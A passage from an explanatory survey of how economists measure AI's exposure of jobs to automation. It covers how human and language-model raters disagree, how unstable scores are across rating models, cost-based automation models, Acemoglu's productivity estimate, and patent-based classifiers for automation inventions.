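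People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task is E1 for 80.8 percent of tasks, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. People put only 15 percent of tasks in E1 and GPT-4 only 14 percent. Two raters who assigned E1 at random at those rates would agree on about 75 percent of tasks, nearly always because neither had chosen E1. The correlation between the two sets of labels is only 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 assigned E1 to roughly one in three of the tasks that people had put in E1.

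The human and language-model raters broadly agreed on whether a task is exposed at all, with or without extra software. Their ratings matched 82.1 percent of the time, against about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. They hardly agreed on which tasks a chatbot can already speed up, which is the judgement closer to actual use.

Averaging over a job's tasks cancels some of the disagreement, and Eloundou and colleagues report that the human and GPT-4 occupation scores agree well, though the highest-scoring occupations still differ. The five occupations with the highest β scores based on human ratings are survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists. Based on GPT-4's ratings, they are mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks.

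### Changing the model that rates

Researchers who use a language model as the rater have to choose which one, and newer models produce different scores. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico gave the same rubric and tasks to three frontier models. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that in this study Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate effects on county employment, the result changed from a significant loss to an insignificant gain depending on the model.

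Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models from three companies rate whether AI would save at least a quarter of the time spent on each of 44 work activities in 25 British occupation groups. The share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model, while mean exposure ranges only from 0.29 to 0.46. The share varies so much because it depends on a cut-off, as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent does.

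The order of the jobs is steadier. The rank correlation between any two of the nine models lies between 0.74 and 0.92. Henseke and colleagues also varied one thing at a time and measured how well a single rating reproduces the ranking, where 1 would be perfect:

| What changes between ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Only the random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
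| The wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| The model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| The company | 0.756 |
| The model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Switching to another version of Google's model changes the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) similarly finds that going back to an older version changes the ranking of roles more than switching between current providers does. Its eight models agree more on the order of tasks than on the level of exposure.

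Some of the agreement on order comes from easy cases. All nine of Henseke and colleagues' models put physical strength and physical stamina at the bottom of the 44 activities, and the three least exposed occupations always rank among the lowest eight of 78. At the top, media professionals rank anywhere from first to fifteenth, depending on the model. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found a similar pattern with three models, which agreed on about 94 or 95 percent of tasks when deciding whether physical work ruled AI out but gave different levels of exposure. Almost any of these ratings can be used to separate office jobs from building work, but they are much less reliable for ranking one office job above another.

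Scores do not always rise as the models doing the rating improve. The public-sector study finds lower scores with earlier models, but Henseke and colleagues find no general rise. Across three generations of Google's models, mean exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then to 0.29, while the scores from OpenAI's models rose and then fell back. A change in the score between two years can therefore reflect a stricter rater as easily as a more capable technology.

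Set-up details that papers seldom discuss can affect ratings as much as the choice of model. For *The Delegation Divide* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated 100 tasks twice with identical prompts, and the two passes agreed almost perfectly (weighted kappa of 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the model rated 25 tasks at once instead of one at a time, the kappa between the two sets of ratings was only 0.60. The interface's default instructions, which describe the model as a coding agent, raised the mean score from 1.33 to 1.64.

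One proposed remedy is to give the models evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label of more than 20 percent of tasks. When the prompt also contained relevant news articles, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, the same increase changed fewer than 1.6 percent. Five people then chose between the labels produced with and without evidence for 200 tasks where the two differed, and a majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70 percent of cases.

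The five people agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.36. The cases were contested and the judges, all from the team or its research group, saw no reasons for either label, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. Still, there is no settled human answer for the models to match. The stability is also limited evidence of accuracy, since a model that reads the same articles each time may repeat the same mistake, and the team notes that news coverage of AI can be promotional.

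Averaging over several models has a similar limit. In Henseke and colleagues' panel, it raises reliability from 0.75 for a single rating to 0.96 for all nine models, but it removes only errors that differ between models. If all nine learned from the same public commentary about which jobs AI threatens, they would agree even where the commentary was wrong.

Newer models have also trained on text that describes how people already use chatbots, so their ratings may partly reflect that use. Henseke and colleagues checked whether later versions raised their scores for the tasks that people most often bring to an AI assistant. They found this in one of six comparisons, between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could not tell whether the newer model had learned from reports of use or understood the work better. If it had learned from reports of use, a score meant to measure feasibility also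 partly measures diffusion.

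## What feasibility scores leave out: missing products, cost and time

Even if every rater, human or machine, agreed on which tasks AI can do, a feasibility score would not measure whether a firm can buy a suitable product, whether it has a reason to pay for it, or how long it would take to put it to use. Several groups of researchers have tried to account for these factors, but their results can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on assumptions that have little to do with what machines can do.

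### Software that nobody has built yet

Eloundou and colleagues give a task half credit, class E2, if a chatbot alone could not halve the time it takes but software built around the chatbot could. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the results depend on that half credit. They had seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET. They kept the 2023 rubric's classes, E0 to E3, but replaced its simple chatbot with an agent that browses the web, fills in forms and works in ordinary office programs under the worker's own login. In their version, a task belongs in E2 only if it needs more than that, such as a direct link to a company's internal databases.

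Each model rated every task twice. In one round it received little more than the task, the occupation and the rubric. In the other it also received up to five relevant passages from about 53,000 news articles and research abstracts, and six facts about the occupation's working conditions. It then had to split the task into two to five steps and base its label on the steps that take most of the worker's time. Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven ratings once with equal weights and once with weights fitted to records of what people use Claude for.

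At the usual half credit, the equally weighted ratings put 69.0 million US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 when the models see no evidence, and 39.0 million when they do. With fitted weights the figures are 49.9 and 30.1 million. The 2023 ratings by GPT-4 give 36.2 million. Changing the credit for E2 and E3 tasks moves the numbers much further:

| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | GPT-4 ratings of 2023 | Seven models with evidence, equal weights | Seven models with evidence, fitted weights |
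|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The 2023 ratings put anywhere from about 4 to 57 percent of workers above the threshold, depending on how much credit E2 and E3 tasks receive, even though the task labels stay the same. For example, an invented job with 20 percent of its tasks in E1 and 50 percent in E2 scores 0.45 (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) at a credit of 0.5 and 0.575 at a credit of 0.75, which moves everyone in that job above the threshold. The 2023 ratings are especially sensitive to this choice because GPT-4 put 41 percent of all tasks in E2 or E3, whereas the newer models, when given evidence, put only 12 to 24 percent there.

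Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give for missing software, because it depends on what the index is for. That seems right for some purposes. An index of what workers can do with today's tools should give no credit, an index of eventual potential should give full credit, and one half fits neither purpose. But if the purpose is to measure exposure within, say, five years, the credit becomes a forecast of how much of the missing software someone will build. Researchers could check that forecast by looking for products that now cover the tasks labelled E2 in 2023.

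The seven models behind the new ratings are fairly small and may underestimate what the largest systems can do, and no people checked the labels. The fitted version gives half the weight to the most cautious model, because 92 percent of tasks show no recorded use and a cautious model best matches those zeros. Some occupations also score very differently in the fitted version than in the 2023 ratings. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

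The missing software may also explain why high exposure has coincided with slow productivity growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that most exposure is in E2, and that firms need time to build the systems that connect AI to their work and check its output.

### Possible but not worth paying for

Even when a product could be built, a worker may be cheaper. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two costs for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 O\*NET tasks that such software might do, such as examining trays for missing items. They then asked people familiar with the jobs how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of an equally accurate system. In their model, a firm automates a task if the system costs less over five years than the workers' time.

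Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 percent of their work checking ingredients. That time is worth roughly $14,000 a year in wages. Svanberg and colleagues put the engineering cost of a full system at $1,765,000, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. Their "bare-bones" version, with free data and free computing, costs $165,000 and then $122,840 a year. Using their discount rate of 5 percent, and adding 45 percent to wages for benefits and other employer costs as they do, one can calculate how large a bakery would have to be:

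| | Bare-bones system | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost over five years | about $723,000 | about $2.87 million |
| Value of one baker's checking time over five years | about $19,000 | about $19,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 38 | about 151 |

The figure for the full system leaves out data and computing, so the true threshold is higher still.

Vision tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming. Svanberg and colleagues found that the vision tasks worth automating at the costs of the time made up 23 percent of that pay, or 0.4 percent of the total. The share rose only to 30 percent when they doubled the value of the system's work, and to 49 percent when they used the bare-bones costs. If costs fell by half every year, half of the vision tasks would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, fewer than half would be worth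 automating by 2042.

Sharing a system had the largest effect. If one system could do every instance of a task across the economy, 88 percent of the pay would be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would happen soon. O\*NET lists finding broken bones in X-rays and finding cancer in ultrasound images under one task, but software that does the first may be no use for the second. Signing up thousands of separate firms is also slow and expensive.

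Most of the same team has since replaced this model. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let a firm automate part of a task. If *v* is the share of a task that consists of looking, and *r* is the share of the looking that the software takes over, then

cost with AI = (1 − v × r) × labour cost + cost of the system

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on labour for a task, and 60 percent of that pays for looking. Software that does 80 percent of the looking saves $480,000 a year, and software that does all of it saves $600,000. The firm will stop short of full automation if the extra accuracy costs more than the $120,000 difference.

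Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. Li and colleagues trained an image model in 80 set-ups that varied its size, the amount of data and the difficulty of the task. They estimate that a small system can replace 80 percent of the human effort in telling two kinds of image apart, while a system 20 times larger, trained on four times as much data, can replace 91 percent. With 500 kinds of image, they estimate 35 percent for the small system and 75 percent for the larger one.

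Li and colleagues find that 11 percent of the pay for vision work is worth automating if each firm builds its own system, most of it through partial automation. The figure is 97 percent if the firms in an industry group share a system. The fall from the 2024 study's 23 percent to 11 percent does not mean that automation has become less attractive, because the newer study uses a different cost model and counts partial savings. Both studies treat wages and tasks as fixed, and the newer one still uses some of the 2024 study's prices for data, computing and engineers.

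It is unclear which of the two cases fits language models. One general chatbot serves millions of users, which spreads its development cost across the economy, so the 97 percent case looks closer for E1 tasks. E2 tasks need software that fits a particular firm's databases and procedures. If each firm has to pay for its own software, the 11 percent case may be closer.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

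In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, turned exposure scores into a forecast for the whole economy. His target was total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

gain = share of the economy exposed × share of that worth automating × cost saving on each task

He multiplied an exposed share of about 20 percent, derived from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, by the 23 percent from Svanberg and colleagues. The result is the 4.6 percent of tasks that, as he explained in Fortune (2024), AI could meaningfully affect within a decade. Multiplying that by an average saving of about 14 percent gives 0.64 percent, close to his published figure of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 percent a year. He also conceded that the models might soon do far more than he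 assumed.

Acemoglu's exposed share of 20 percent depends on how he read a label. Besides assigning the classes E0 to E3, Eloundou and colleagues rated how much of each task AI could complete: none, under 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent or all of it. For convenience they numbered these ratings 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of the work, and left out all tasks with that rating because he counted only tasks above half. Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that analyses public policy, assumes that AI could do 70 percent of the work in those tasks. From the same ratings, he gets an exposed share of 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's.

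The 23 percent is a bigger problem, because it describes custom-built vision systems and Acemoglu applied it to generative AI. Putting the later estimates into his formula, with the saving held at 14 percent, shows how much this matters:

| Share of exposed work worth automating | Gain with 20% exposed | Gain with 40% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (Li and colleagues, each firm alone) | 0.3% | 0.6% |
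| 23% (Svanberg and colleagues, each firm alone) | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 97% (Li and colleagues, shared within an industry group) | 2.7% | 5.4% |

None of these is a forecast, because the new figures also come from vision work. The highest is still about 18 times the lowest, and nobody has measured the middle number for language models. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) argues more generally that researchers rarely estimate such inputs directly.

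One way around the problem is to start with tasks for which people already use AI. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two methods, explains that Anthropic skips the profitability step on the grounds that workers who use Claude have already decided it is worth it. Anthropic estimates 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. Even the lowest figure is more than ten times Acemoglu's. But Anthropic sells Claude, and workers can find a tool worth using even if it saves less time than Anthropic assumes.

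In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Economists disagree about whether the national statistics show gains from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, while Brynjolfsson thought the gains were finally becoming visible. A month later another economist, aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, interpreted a large upward revision to the figures as a sign of AI gains.

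### Putting dates on potential

Acemoglu assumed a period of ten years without deriving it. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, had tried to work out the timing in *A Future That Works* (2017). Its researchers started with a feasibility score, rating which work activities existing technology could automate, and estimated that it could automate about half of all paid work activities worldwide.

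They then estimated how long each of four steps would take. The technology has to become good enough for the activity, suppliers have to turn it into a product, the product has to become cheaper than local workers, and firms have to adopt it, which they do along an S-shaped curve modelled on earlier technologies. Suppose, with invented dates, that machines can do an activity well in 2025 and a product appears in 2028. Its price falls below local wages in 2032 in a rich country and in 2045 in a poor one. If adoption then takes 15 years, it is complete in 2047 in the rich country and in 2060 in the poor one, although the activity has the same feasibility score in both.

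In 2017, McKinsey's middle scenario had half of the work activities of the time automated by 2055, but the researchers said it could happen as early as 2035 or as late as 2075. In 2023, after the arrival of generative AI, McKinsey revised the range to 2030–2060, with a midpoint of 2045, ten years earlier than before. Svanberg and colleagues cite another McKinsey report from 2023 that estimated adoption at between 4 and 55 percent, and ask what anyone should conclude from such imprecise predictions.

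The range is wide because it reflects four uncertain steps, but outsiders cannot check them. The research group Epoch AI notes in a review of automation forecasts that McKinsey's ratings are proprietary and that McKinsey does not publish results by occupation.

The review found that only surveys of AI researchers gave explicit dates, and these vary even more. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the median answer was that machines would be able to do all the tasks of a truck driver or a retail salesperson within ten years, but would take about 80 years to be able to do those of every occupation. In a 2018 survey, people at machine-learning conferences estimated how much of all human work machines would be able to do in ten years, and their answers ranged from 10 to 100 percent. Both surveys asked about technical ability, so firms would need additional time to adopt the technology.

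Arnon uses a simpler method than McKinsey's. He takes the share of tasks that will eventually be profitable to automate and phases it in at the speed workplaces adopted earlier technologies. Computers, the internet and cloud services each reached 40 to 50 percent of workers about ten years after their mass-market launch. Generative AI is spreading somewhat faster, with 26 percent of US workers already using it in late 2024. Arnon projects that AI's contribution to productivity growth will peak at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that AI will have raised the level of productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035. He assumes that AI will follow the same adoption curve as the earlier technologies, and that the share of workers who use a tool at all is a good guide to how many tasks it automates.

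### Bottlenecks that gave way

Feasibility scores also go out of date. After thirteen years, Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks (creative work, social work, and perception and manipulation) look very different from one another.

AI has advanced furthest in creative work. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires original proofs. In more ordinary creative work, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI improves what individuals produce but makes the results more alike.

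There is less evidence about work that needs social skills. One study that Arnon lists tested an AI voice agent that interviewed job applicants, a task that seems to need the social perceptiveness on Frey and Osborne's list. The number of people who started a job rose by 17 percent, and retention rose by 18 percent. The study covers only one kind of conversation, so it provides little evidence about nursing or negotiating.

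Li and colleagues' results suggest that software can do most of the work of telling good parts from bad ones, at least where a firm can afford it. They don't show that machines can handle the parts, and the newer scores are not much help on that question. The 2026 rubric of Mouchel and colleagues assumes that the AI has no physical sensors or moving parts, and it puts mostly physical tasks in E0. Manual jobs therefore score low because of an assumption about chatbots, so their scores are not evidence about robots.

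Researchers nevertheless keep using old scores. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the 2023 ratings still feature in employment studies published in 2026.

### Testing systems on real work

Researchers can also test AI on a task instead of judging whether it could do it. Arnon averages seven trials of generative AI, in fields such as customer service, programming and job interviews, and finds a labour saving of about 25 percent. Under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed only if the saving is at least 50 percent, so a task with the average saving would not qualify. Most of these trials used models from 2023 or earlier, though, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70 percent of experiments concern simple, well-defined tasks. They also found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials but 15 to 30 percent in the field, where conditions are more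 realistic.

The exposure rubric also leaves out differences between workers, because it has raters imagine a worker of average expertise. In controlled experiments on simple tasks, the gains go mainly to inexperienced and weaker workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect that some of these workers hand in the AI's output unchanged, which looks more like automation than help. For complex tasks, the evidence on who gains is mixed.

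A capable system does not always help the person who uses it. In a field experiment that Li and colleagues describe, seeing an AI's predictions made radiologists' diagnoses more accurate only when the radiologists could combine the predictions with what else they knew about the case. Other work that Li and colleagues cite suggests letting the software decide the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the uncertain ones to people. A rater who reads a one-line task description cannot foresee how a hospital will divide the work, though that division may determine how much time the software saves.

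A trial measures what one tool did for one group of workers, whereas the exposure ratings estimate what a whole class of systems could do for anyone in the job. Most trials have used GPT-based models, and their results, like the ratings, become outdated as models improve. Trials also take far more effort than having a model label 18,796 tasks, so most occupations have no trial results to compare with their ratings.

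## Deciding which patents are about automation

Few occupations have trial results, but patents cover nearly every kind of work and go back many decades. Patent offices have no general category for automation, so researchers must decide which inventions to count. Two of the best-known rules for doing this classify about a quarter of all machinery patents differently.

### What a patent contains

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to exploit an invention for up to 20 years. In return, the owner has to let the patent office publish how the invention works. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious. Owners pay annual fees to keep a patent in force, and they let many patents lapse.

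A patent has a title, a short abstract, drawings, a long description and a set of claims, which are numbered statements of what the owner may stop others from copying. Examiners add class codes that place the invention in a hierarchy of technical fields. For example, B25 covers hand tools and workshop equipment, B25J covers manipulators such as robot arms, and B25J13 covers the controls for manipulators. The most detailed version of the system has about 250,000 codes, which describe the invention but not whose work it affects.

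A patent's filing and grant dates can be years apart, and researchers differ on which date to use and on what to count. Inventors often patent one invention in several countries, and these patents together form a "family". Some researchers count only families with filings in at least two countries, reasoning that inventors seldom pay for foreign protection unless they expect the invention to be valuable. Others count every patent that one office grants.

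### A classifier trained on 560 patents

*Benign Effects of Automation* (Mann and Püttmann, 2023) defines an automation patent as one that describes a device that "carries out a process independently". The device can be a machine, an algorithm or a computer program, and people may start and supervise it. It has to be reasonably complete and have a recognisable use, which rules out minor parts. It does not have to replace a worker, so the definition covers a gaming machine and an information terminal for funeral homes as well as cash machines and assembly robots.

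They chose a broad definition because requiring machines to replace workers would have assumed the effect they wanted to measure. As a result, their count includes inventions that don't affect anyone's job.

Researchers drew 560 US patents at random, with similar numbers from each year, and labelled each by hand as an automation patent or not. A second person reviewed every label. A program then reduced words to their stems, so that "automated" and "automatically" both became "automat", and kept the 623 stems that best separated the two groups. "Automat" was the most informative, followed by "output" and "execut".

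The classifier that learned from these labels uses a method called Naive Bayes. It starts with the odds that any patent is about automation and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

odds after reading = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × …

Each *r* is the frequency of a word in automation patents divided by its frequency in other patents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of patents are about automation, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. If "automat" is six times as common in automation patents, finding it raises the odds to 2 to 1. If "output" is twice as common, also finding that word raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent, although "automat" and "output" often occur together.

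Mann and Püttmann tested the classifier on 199 unseen patents. It agreed with the human label in 77 percent of cases, with a false positive rate of 23 percent and a false negative rate of 22 percent. On the usual reading of those rates, if 250 of 1,000 patents are about automation, the classifier finds 195 of them and wrongly adds about 170 others, so nearly half of the patents it labels as automation are mislabelled. The true share may be lower, because Mann and Püttmann report that the classifier and the human labellers each labelled about a quarter of the training sample as automation, which does not fit such high error rates.

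They then classified all 5 million US patents for inventions granted between 1976 and 2014. They counted most chemical and pharmaceutical patents as not automation, because these often use words like "automatic" in another sense. The share of automation patents rose from 23 percent in 1976 to 59 percent in 2014, and their number rose from 16,000 to 160,000 a year. If the error rates in this classification were constant over time, the errors would have made the rise look smaller than it was.

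Changes in the law may have contributed to the rise in automation patents. Until the 1980s, inventors could patent software in the United States only in connection with an industrial process, but the rules then loosened. Mann and Püttmann argue that the law changed along with the technology, so the rise mainly reflects new inventions. That is plausible, but the largest increase was in computers and communications, where the legal change mattered most.

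### From patents to the industries that use them

A software company may patent a program that only banks use, so counting patents by the inventor's industry would credit the software industry with the banks' automation. Mann and Püttmann avoided this by using Canadian records from 1978 to 1993, in which patent officers noted the industries likely to use each invention. The records for patents granted between 1990 and 1993 show how often each class code appeared with each industry.

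If the officers linked a code equally to two industries, a patent with only that code adds half a patent to each. If the patent also has a second code, each of the two industries gets a quarter of the patent, and the other half goes to the industries linked to the second code.

This procedure assigns 79 percent of automation patents to manufacturing and few to finance or retail, possibly in part because the links predate online shopping and banking. Mann and Püttmann acknowledge that the matching becomes less exact further from the early 1990s.

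They treat their figures as showing where an invention could be applied, not where it is used. This is a more modest claim than the "actual technology diffusion" of Meindl and colleagues. Measuring actual use, they explain, would require knowing which products contain a patented invention and where people use those products.

### Keywords that select class codes

*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) defines automation more narrowly, as inventions that allow equipment to replace workers in some tasks. It covers only machinery patents, which make up about 18 percent of patents.

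Most of the keywords come from earlier research on factory technology, including "robot", "numerical control" and "flexible manufacturing". The list also includes "labor", because a machinery patent that mentions labour usually describes a way to save it. "Automat" counts only if it occurs at least five times, or at least twice in the same sentence as a word such as "warehouse" or "welding". This rule is meant to exclude patents on products such as automatic transmissions.

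The keywords do not classify patents directly. Hémous and colleagues used them to classify the codes:

1. Take the roughly 268,000 machinery applications at the European Patent Office (EPO) that have a description in English.
2. For each class code, and for some combinations of codes, calculate the share of applications that contain a keyword.
3. Mark the code as an automation code if the share exceeds 0.48, the level that only the top 5 percent of machinery codes reach. A looser version uses 0.40, the level for the top 10 percent.
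4. Count every patent in the world that has at least one automation code.

They classify patents by their technology codes because inventors describe similar machines in different words, so the wording of hundreds of patents together is a stronger signal than the wording of one. For example, of two patents on automated storage cabinets, one contains the words "automatic" and "robot", while the other contains no keyword but still describes a labour-saving machine. Both count as automation patents because they have a code for storing articles in warehouses, and 58 percent of applications with that code contain a keyword. The drawback is that a plain storage rack with the same code would count too.

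The method also works for patents whose text is not available. Of about 549,000 machinery inventions from 1997 to 2011 with filings in at least two patent offices, only about 82,000 have an English description at the EPO.

Hémous and colleagues applied their stricter rule to the 737,711 US machinery patents that Mann and Püttmann had also classified:

| | Automation for Mann and Püttmann | Not automation for Mann and Püttmann |
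|---|---|---|
| Automation for Hémous and colleagues | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Not automation for Hémous and colleagues | 23.2% | 67.4% |

Hémous and colleagues count 9.4 percent of the patents as automation, and Mann and Püttmann count 29.8 percent. Their two rules agree on 74 percent of patents, but picking patents at random at those rates would give 66 percent agreement.

### The "fourth industrial revolution" list

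Meindl and colleagues built their occupation scores on a list of fields that has little to do with either definition. The EPO's *Patents and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017) uses "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to mean the full integration of information and communication technology into factories, homes, vehicles, businesses and infrastructure. Qualifying inventions combine computing, connectivity, data exchange and smart devices.

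The EPO's examiners named about 320 ranges of class codes in which they expected to find Fourth Industrial Revolution inventions. They then searched the full text of the patents in those ranges and kept only those that involve data exchange and meet further conditions about communication, computing and devices. They sorted these patents into 16 fields in three groups: core technologies such as connectivity, enabling technologies such as AI and 3D systems, and application areas such as vehicles and manufacturing. The EPO's *Patents and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) extended the list to about 368 ranges and 19 fields, and found that these technologies accounted for more than 11 percent of the world's patenting in 2018.

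The text search matters because some of the code ranges are very broad. One range on the 2017 list covers types of traction couplings, the hitches that connect a trailer to a vehicle, so using the codes alone will count patents on ordinary tow bars as fourth industrial revolution patents.

Menéndez De Medina, Nomaler and Verspagen (2023), in *Identification of Fourth Industrial Revolution technologies using PATSTAT data*, object that researchers outside the EPO cannot replicate the 2020 procedure, and publish their own search queries as an alternative. The codes in the 2017 list are easier to reuse, and Minniti, Prettner and Venturini use them to identify 4IR patents in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*.

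Many 4IR patents concern leisure rather than work. In 2018 inventors filed about 10,400 patent families in consumer goods, a field that includes smart toys and wearable devices, and about 4,100 in industrial applications. Because not all 4IR patents are automation patents, Meindl and colleagues match patents to task descriptions to pick out the ones that are relevant to jobs.

### One lift, three answers

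The three rules can classify the same patent differently. For example, a hypothetical patent might cover a lift controller that takes calls from each floor and selects which car should answer.

Mann and Püttmann's rule would almost certainly count a lift control device as automation if it runs without human intervention. Their classifier marks 97 percent of the patents under one code for lift control systems as automation. Under the stricter rule of Hémous and colleagues, only 1 percent of the patents under that code count, because few lift patents contain the keywords the rule looks for. Hémous and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that lifts no longer replace people in existing tasks. The same invention would have replaced people when lifts had attendants, so whether an invention automates work can depend on when it appears.

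The EPO's rule does not depend on whether a technology works independently or replaces workers. A patent for a lift controller wired only to its own call buttons would probably fail the search for data exchange. If the inventor added sensors that report faults over the internet, the patent could qualify, provided that its codes are on the examiners' list, even though the lift would carry people as before.

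The two methods disagree in the opposite direction on robot grippers. Hémous and colleagues count every patent under the code for gripping heads as automation, but Mann and Püttmann count only half, partly because they exclude inventions that are just parts of a machine.

### Patents follow wages

Hémous and colleagues built their measure to find out whether expensive labour leads to more automation inventions. Companies that make automation equipment sell it in many countries, so their incentive to invent should depend on what their customers pay workers.

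They had no data on those customers, so they estimated each company's markets from the countries where it had patented its machinery inventions between 1971 and 1994. They gave each country a weight, adjusted for the size of its economy, and used the weights to average labour costs across 41 countries. In their main sample of 3,236 companies, they compared labour costs from 1995 to 2009 with automation patents filed two years later.

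For example, one German machine maker might have a weight of 0.3 on France and another a weight of 0.1. If pay for low-skilled workers rises by 10 percent in France and nowhere else, the average wage that the first company's customers pay rises by about 3 percent, and the second's by about 1 percent. The strictest comparisons use only such differences between companies from the same country, so a German tax reform that affects both makers equally cannot explain the result.

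A 1 percent rise in low-skill wages led to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. If the effect were 3 percent, the first German company would file about 9 percent more, and the second about 3 percent more. Higher pay for high-skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, which fits the idea that customers need skilled people to program and maintain the machines. An equal rise in everyone's pay would therefore have little effect, because automation patents respond to the pay of low-skilled workers relative to that of skilled ones.

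The same companies' other machinery patents showed no clear response to wages. This is the best evidence that a general boom in machinery did not cause the result, because a boom should have raised both kinds of patent.

Evidence from two policy changes also suggests that automation patenting rises with the cost of low-paid labour. Automation patents rose with minimum wages in a smaller set of 22 countries, although the estimates are less precise. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which made low-paid labour cheaper, had the opposite effect. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patenting grew about 27 percent less at a foreign company with a tenth of its market weight in Germany than at one with none. The gap narrowed after 2010, perhaps because the effect was temporary or because the financial crisis distorted the later figures.

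The weights are only a proxy for sales, though they match trade in machinery closely. Hémous and colleagues found that the effect of wages holds for robots, but they found no significant effect for computer-controlled machine tools, where they had fewer companies. They did not study software or AI, so 4IR patents may not respond to wages as strongly.

At least for machinery, wages affect both patenting and employment, so a researcher can't treat a patent count as an independent measure of technology when comparing it with employment. If packers' wages rise sharply, warehouses hire fewer packers, and equipment makers, expecting more customers, file more patents on packing machines. The researcher will then find that jobs fell where patents rose, even if no warehouse ever bought one of the new machines.

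Because patenting responds to wages, patents also have an advantage over feasibility scores, which leave out labour costs. Inventors work on machines they expect to sell, so patents concentrate where automation looks profitable as well as possible. But these are only equipment makers' expectations, and customers may not buy the machines.

Mann and Püttmann tried to isolate inventions that do not respond to the US labour market by using patents held by foreigners, governments, universities and public research institutes. They assumed that foreigners respond mainly to conditions at home. Hémous and colleagues' evidence undermines that assumption, because foreign companies changed their inventions in response to German wages. A foreign company that takes out a US patent also probably plans to sell in the United States. University and government patents are a safer choice, although US companies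 hold the most-cited patents, which probably matter more to industry.

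## Matching patents to the tasks workers do

The rules for choosing automation patents don't identify whose work each invention affects. To find out, economists calculate the text similarity between patents and job descriptions, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. The main difficulty is that patents and job descriptions can use different words for the same task. An inventor may write "acquiring a physiological signal" where a job description has "take the patient's pulse".

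### Matching verbs and nouns

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, reduced each O\*NET task statement to pairs of a verb and its object, and did the same with the titles of patents on a given technology. Webb tried the method on software and industrial robots before turning to AI. For AI, Webb compiled 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents, according to the Brookings article *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

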